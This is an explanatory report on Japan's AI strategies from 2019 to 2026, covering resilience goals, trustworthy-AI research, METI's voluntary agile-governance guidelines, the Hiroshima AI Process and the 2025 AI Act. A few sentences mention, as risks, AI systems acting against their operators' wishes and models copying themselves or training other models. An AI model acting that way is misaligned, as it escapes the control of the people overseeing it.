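These would help with the first two simulations and part of the fifth. None of them mentions rescue, shelters or coordination between governments, although poor coordination was one of the failures that led the council to create Objective 0. The outline names no ministry to combine the pieces and gives no budget or completion date for a national twin.

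### Which parts of the disaster work were new

Much of this work had started earlier. Disaster prevention was already part of a priority field in 2019. By June 2021 the transport ministry had released 3D models of 56 cities. The 2021 edition included a platform to reproduce the country's land and infrastructure digitally and a system, due in FY2022, for sharing satellite data on disaster damage.

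In 2021 and 2022 the council made disaster prevention, previously half of one field, a top-level objective and added pandemics alongside it. The Japanese name reflected the wider ambition, changing from 国土強靭化 (strengthening the country's land) to 国家強靭化 (strengthening the state). English uses "national resilience" for both. The new elements were planning for recovery, modelling how people and organisations behave in a disaster, and linking all the simulations. The council also noted that the digital twin could help protect civilians during an armed attack.

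Planetary resilience was a new heading, but it is the vaguest part of the strategy. The council pointed to research on the lockdowns of early 2020, when a huge fall in economic activity brought too little relief for the environment, and concluded that the structure of society and industry had to change. This is a reasonable inference, since reducing activity is an expensive way to cut emissions. The council also discussed biodiversity in cities and an economy that restores nature, an idea it admitted was still abstract. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) lists only three measures, none with a target: AI for sustainable farming, analysis of satellite data on greenhouse gases, and ways to make biodiversity visible.

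### Three assumptions to abandon

In the part on social implementation, the council first criticized attitudes to AI in Japan. It thought most people saw AI as a way to replace workers and cut costs, and that some were ignoring changes abroad in the groundless hope that Japan would catch up. It asked them to give up three assumptions.

The first was that AI replaces human work. The council accepted that it sometimes should, when AI is more accurate than people or when a few mistakes do not matter. But many jobs need a very wide range of information or, like surgery, allow no errors. If firms consider AI only where it can do the whole job, they will find few uses for it. This was good practical advice in 2022, but it depends on how capable the systems are, and AI can do more jobs alone as they improve.

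It also called for an end to the belief that only engineers can understand AI. A manager can learn what a product does from other companies' experience and buy it ready-made. Of the strategy's advice, this is the most relevant today, because anyone can now try a general-purpose chatbot without an engineer.

Last, the council questioned the assumption that data is everything. A firm with little data can launch a service, collect data from its users, improve the AI and attract more users, and the council considered this loop more important than the initial stock of data. The crisis part uses the same idea and cites a business book co-written by Kazuhiro Obara, the futurist in the study group. The idea is a useful correction to the 2019 strategy, which relied heavily on data from factories, farms and hospitals that nobody had yet collected. Those data are worth little until a service uses them.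 But the loop also favours companies that already have many users, and most of the largest were American or Chinese.

The council then set goals for reliability, data, skilled people, government use and Japan's strong fields. Under the data goal, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) included a plan for the communications ministry to collect and build Japanese-language datasets and large language models. The plan was one of dozens of items and came seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

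### Government as a user, and the strong fields

In 2022, the council wrote that many central government bodies had still not adopted AI. It wanted them to buy products already on the market, improve their services and encourage others to adopt AI too. It compared the change to the switch from film to digital cameras, and warned that a government that kept using old methods could hold back the rest of society.

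In June 2021 the Cabinet Office (内閣府) promised guidelines for introducing AI in national agencies by the end of that fiscal year, March 2022, but in April 2022 the council was still promising to draw them up. The outline lists only three main measures for government use: a national tool to help child guidance centres judge which cases are urgent, new technology for maintaining infrastructure, and research on machine translation. Only the child protection tool is designed for a specific decision that officials make. It is also a risky place to start, because a child could die if an urgent case is missed.

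For industry, the council wanted investment to concentrate on fields where Japan already had good technology and data, especially drug discovery and materials science. This target is better defined than "real world industry", because a laboratory can test an AI system's suggestions and feed the results back into it. But the same section dilutes this focus by adding food, tourism and anime, then seven problems that Japan should tackle with AI. These are the six priority fields of 2020 plus national security, for which the defence ministry was to study military uses of AI. With so many priorities, ministries had little guidance on what to leave out.

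### Fewer dates and numbers in the main text

The 2021 edition gives a deadline and the responsible ministries for nearly every measure. The main text of the 2022 edition has only goals. The outline for ministers includes the ministries' names again but not the deadlines, and it lists some projects more than once. Research on forecasting weather, earthquakes and floods, for example, appears four times, including as a measure for Responsible AI.

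The detailed lists probably moved to an annex. The 2021 edition had one, in which the Cabinet Office (内閣府) numbered each measure, recorded its progress and listed its follow-up measure. A Cabinet Office agenda for a study group meeting includes a draft annex to AI Strategy 2022. In a July 2022 status report on the previous year's measures, the Cabinet Office stated that AI Strategy 2022 contained the measures for FY2022 onwards. Ministries could therefore still have tracked their projects, but anyone who read only the strategy could no longer see who had to do what by when.

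Some goals for particular fields also disappeared from the main text, including the 2025 target for farmers and the aim of eliminating traffic accidents caused by human error. So did the estimate that labour productivity had to grow by more than 6% a year for ten years. The council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議) still wrote that Japan needed a very bold change in industrial structure to match the US, Germany and France, but no longer gave a growth rate or a date. The new footnote lists output per hour in 2019, in 2015 dollars, as $47.6 for Japan, $71.6 for the US and $66.7 for Germany, and includes a figure for Britain instead of France.

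## How did the strategies try to make AI trustworthy, and what rules followed?

From 2019 to 2022, the strategies treated trust mainly as a research problem, while the economy ministry (METI) wrote voluntary guidelines for companies. After ChatGPT's release, Japan helped set international rules for advanced AI, opened a safety institute and passed an AI law, but it still relies mostly on rules without penalties.

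### One page on ethics

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council gave ethics a single page of AI Strategy 2019. It warned that pursuing convenience too far could make AI's harmful effects worse. Ministries were to establish the seven Social Principles in Japanese society by FY2020 and build a multilateral framework around them by FY2021, partly to prevent "ethics dumping", where researchers do unethical work in countries with loose rules.

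The first measure called for getting the principles to take root (定着化). The council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議) repeated it in the 2021 edition and moved the deadline to FY2021. The measure was too vague to check because neither edition defines what would count as success.

The international work went better, partly because Japan hosted several of the important meetings. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications traces the discussions at the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, back to a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016. According to METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022), the Social Principles contributed to the recommendation on AI that the OECD adopted in May 2019. A month later, the G20, chaired by Japan, adopted principles that drew on the OECD's. This extended the agreement to China, India and Russia, which belong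 to the G20 but not the OECD, although neither text is legally binding.

Japan also joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) at its launch in June 2020, and chaired it for a year from the end of 2022. In GPAI, governments, companies and experts work together on "responsible AI" and other themes. In 2021 the council wrote that Japan should work with other countries, including on standards, so that Japanese social and economic activity would not face excessive restrictions.

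### Trusted Quality AI

The technical side of trust was in the research programme, under the heading Trusted Quality AI. In 2019 the council set four goals for FY2025:

- **Privacy:** technology that protects personal data well enough for organisations to share more of it.
- **Bias:** theories and techniques to remove a broad range of biases from data, algorithms and the way people operate AI.
- **Explanation:** an account of why deep learning works, a way to understand the basis of its judgements, and tools that help people use those judgements.
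- **Quality assurance:** methods to define what an AI system is for and to test its quality within those limits, especially for high-risk uses.

The quality goal was the most practical because it did not require researchers to understand everything inside a model. For example, an AI system that reliably finds cracks in concrete bridges may be useless on steel ones. A test can show that it works on concrete, and a clear statement of its limits can stop an inspector from using it on steel.

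In June 2020 the research institute AIST published a guideline on managing the quality of machine learning. AI developers needed such guidance because customers sometimes asked them to guarantee or measure a system's quality, which was difficult when nobody could see how the system reached its results, according to METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021).

The 2021 edition replaced the bias goal in the research table with a broader goal of basic technology for AI safety and reliability, still due by FY2025. The new goal does not mention bias, and it is harder to tell whether researchers have met it.

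### Responsible AI and the risks it covered

AI Strategy 2022 used a different term, Responsible AI, for systems that are fair, transparent, secure and accountable. It supported explainable AI, ethical design from the start and audits of systems in use, but did not specify who would carry out the audits or what standard they would apply.

It also backed federated learning, which lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose hospitals in Japan and India want to train a model on patient scans that they cannot share. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. But nobody can inspect all the training data, so it is harder to notice if one participant has tampered with its share.

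The main risks the government named were tampering, racial and gender bias, results that people could not check, and the mishandling of personal data. It also warned that cities would become more vulnerable to system failures as they came to depend on AI. The government divided security work into protecting AI from attack ("Security for AI") and using AI for defence ("AI for Security"), for example to gather and analyse information on attacks and automate parts of the response.

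The 2022 strategy presents much of the work on trustworthy AI as a way to get more people to use AI. The government listed "concern over the reliability of AI" as an obstacle to adoption, and hoped that a reputation for quality and security would help Japanese services sell abroad. Making AI more reliable serves both purposes, but a government that mainly wants to reduce public concern may be tempted to settle for better publicity.

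Neither the 2022 strategy nor the ethics chapters of 2019 and 2021 discuss humans losing control of advanced AI. METI limited its 2021 report to "weak AI", meaning systems for particular tasks, and especially machine learning. METI (2022), a report by the ministry's study group on governance, came closest to the subject. It warned that people would be much less able to predict and control "systems of systems", such as the connected payment and transport systems of a smart city. The report was concerned with complexity and who should be responsible for damage, rather than with an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

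### How agile governance works

In the ethics chapter of the 2021 edition of the AI strategy, the council asked ministries to study how Japan should govern AI through regulation, standards, guidelines and audits, with the aim of improving both competitiveness and public acceptance. The term "agile governance" is often associated with Japan's AI policy, but it does not appear in that chapter or in the English text of AI Strategy 2022. The idea, in which governments and companies keep reviewing and adjusting their rules, came from METI's study group, which set it out in two *Governance Innovation* reports in 2020 and 2021.

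The group thought detailed laws go out of date, so it wanted laws to state the result that society needs and leave companies more freedom over how to achieve it. One of its examples is Japan's law on high-pressure gas, which normally requires plants to shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, plants that meet conditions such as using real-time data and managing risk to an advanced standard have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping, though they must still carry out inspections. Agile governance can therefore work within binding law, although METI's version for AI was voluntary.

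METI applied the approach to AI in guidelines for companies that develop or operate machine-learning systems or supply data for them. The guidelines have six stages. A bank that wants AI to screen loan applications might go through them like this:

1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The bank weighs faster decisions against the chance of unfairly rejecting good customers. It also considers whether the public would accept the system and whether its own staff have enough experience with AI. It may decide to go no further, or to use the system only for small loans.
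2. **Set goals.** It decides that the system must not put women at a disadvantage. A company that thinks its risks are too minor to need goals should be ready to explain why.
3. **Design the management system.** The bank compares its goal with the current state of the system and finds that its old lending records include few women who own businesses. It collects more data and has staff review rejections. It also trains those staff, agrees with its software supplier who will handle errors, and plans its response to complaints.
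4. **Put it into practice.** The bank keeps records so that it can explain how the AI system and the controls around it are working, and considers publishing some of this information.
5. **Evaluate.** People who neither designed nor ran the controls check whether they work. The bank may also ask customers and outside experts.
6. **Analyse again.** A year later, the technology and public opinion have changed. The bank goes back to the first stage and may change the goals themselves.

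The last stage distinguishes this process from ordinary quality control, under which a bank could meet its original goal every year and still miss a new problem, such as age discrimination.

METI treated its own guidelines the same way, calling them a "living document". It published *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* in July 2021 and replaced it with Ver. 1.1 in January 2022.

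The approach depends on people noticing and correcting harm, which is an important limit. Relying on correction is reasonable for a biased loan system, where the bank can reopen rejected applications. It is much less suitable for failures too serious to correct afterward, where most of the protection has to come from the first stage.

### The argument over voluntary rules

In July 2021 METI concluded that binding requirements for AI across all sectors were "unnecessary at the moment". *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the January 2022 guidelines as confirmation of this "soft-law approach".

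METI had several arguments for preferring voluntary guidance to binding law. Lawmakers cannot keep up with the technology, and companies know far more than officials about their own systems. The same technology can also carry very different risks depending on its use. People choose to unlock their phones with facial recognition and can stop if it works badly, but they cannot opt out of cameras that follow them through a city. Rules designed for experienced companies might also discourage smaller ones from using AI.

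These are good reasons not to regulate every AI system in the same way, but weaker reasons to have no binding rules for the riskiest uses. METI based its conclusion partly on comments that companies and industry groups had sent to the European Commission. Most favoured soft law, and none supported binding rules for all AI. But METI also reported that the comments were generally favourable towards binding rules for identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies. For city cameras, METI suggested only that Japan might need to consider operational guidelines.

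METI's other main reason was that a government handbook could help consumers learn to use AI wisely. Yet it also cited a European consumer survey in which 43% of respondents felt they did not get enough information about AI, and it accepted that better consumer literacy would not be enough unless companies provided that information.

Companies can ignore voluntary rules, and METI admitted that they might not have enough incentive to follow its guidelines. It suggested more publicity, or extra points in government contract bids for companies that respect AI principles. The second idea is more promising because companies that ignored the principles would be at a disadvantage in bidding, but it would have little effect on firms that do not sell to the state. Some companies worried instead that customers and officials would treat a voluntary checklist as compulsory.

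METI also relied on existing law, which provided a real safeguard. Companies that follow METI's guidelines must still obey every other law, and the ministry wanted the regulators of cars and health care to handle AI in those fields. A revised law on medicines and medical devices, with an approval system suited to AI products, took effect in September 2020, and changes to the privacy law gave people more power to stop companies using their data. The protection is weaker where no regulator is clearly responsible. The government's own use of AI was another weakness, and METI found little progress on rules for it.

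In April 2021, the European Commission instead proposed an AI Act that would require companies selling high-risk AI to show that it met legal requirements before putting it on the market. They would then have to monitor it, report serious incidents and give documents to the authorities, which could punish violations.

METI's study group also accepted penalties, but wanted them to encourage companies to share information. The group thought that if a company had done its best and an AI system still caused harm, further punishment would do little to prevent the next accident. It suggested setting up committees to investigate the causes, and deferring prosecution to get companies to disclose what they knew. Aviation investigators work in a similar way, and the approach is sensible for accidents, but the EU's model is stronger for dealing with a company that never tried to reduce its risks.

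### ChatGPT and the search for a new strategy

By April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted to replace AI Strategy 2022. The party's report, *The AI White Paper* (2023), opens with the need for a new national strategy, beginning with the social impact of large language models. The rest covers building up Japan's ability to develop AI, using it thoroughly in government, encouraging private use, and taking a new approach to regulation. Several of these aims were already in the 2022 strategy. The main change was much greater emphasis on language models.

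The government set up an AI Strategy Council in May 2023 instead of issuing another edition of the strategy, and the council produced a tentative summary of the issues that month, according to a timeline by Ichikawa (2025). In its draft innovation strategy for 2023, the government promised support for Japanese generative AI and named copyright infringement and the disclosure of confidential information as risks, as Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* reported. Leaks had already been a concern in 2022, but copyright had become much more urgent because the new systems could produce text and images that resembled the work they were trained on.

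As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) presents these principles as the most notable example of Japan's international leadership on responsible AI. They helped fill the gap that the Social Principles had left on developers' duties. The accompanying code of conduct is voluntary, but it covers dangers that the Japanese strategies did not, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

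Japan then set up the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, after Britain and the US had created similar bodies. Foreign Press Center Japan (2025) describes it as a hub of knowledge on AI safety. The institute was a permanent organisation, though not a regulator, whereas Trusted Quality AI under the 2019 strategy had been a set of research projects spread across ministries.

In April 2024 METI and the communications ministry combined their earlier guidelines into the joint *AI Guidelines for Business*, which are still voluntary and still use agile governance. METI's 2022 guidelines were for developers, operators and data suppliers, but the new ones also address companies that simply use AI in their work. This change is useful because a bank that buys a finished AI product can cause as much harm with it as a bank that runs its own.

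### A law without penalties

Parliament passed an AI Act on 28 May 2025. The act departed from METI's 2021 position, but less than its name suggests, because it contains no penalties and mainly gives duties to the government. It required a national plan for AI and created an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister, which ranks above the council under the Chief Cabinet Secretary that had adopted the earlier strategies.

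According to Foreign Press Center Japan, the government's measures now include analysing cases where AI has infringed people's rights and considering how to respond. This gives officials a way to learn from harm, as agile governance requires. But if a company refuses to change, officials still have to rely on other laws or public pressure.

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan under the act on 23 December 2025. In it, the government acknowledged, much as ministers had in 2019, that Japan was falling behind in AI development and investment and that the use of AI in daily life and business was still limited. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it emphasizes "trustworthy AI", according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). The plan's three principles are to balance innovation with risk, to work with other countries,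 and to take an "agile" approach by repeatedly planning, acting and checking. The third principle brought METI's idea into the national plan more than three years after AI Strategy 2022 had left it out.

The ministries updated the business guidelines again on 31 March 2026. The company TIMEWELL reports that the new version is the first to deal explicitly with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and with "physical AI" such as robots. These systems go well beyond the "weak AI" that METI had in mind in 2021. TIMEWELL also reports that the government plans to expand the AI Safety Institute to about 200 staff, similar in size to the British institute. A larger institute could test these systems before companies use them. The government revised the Basic Plan in July 2026, seven months after adopting it.
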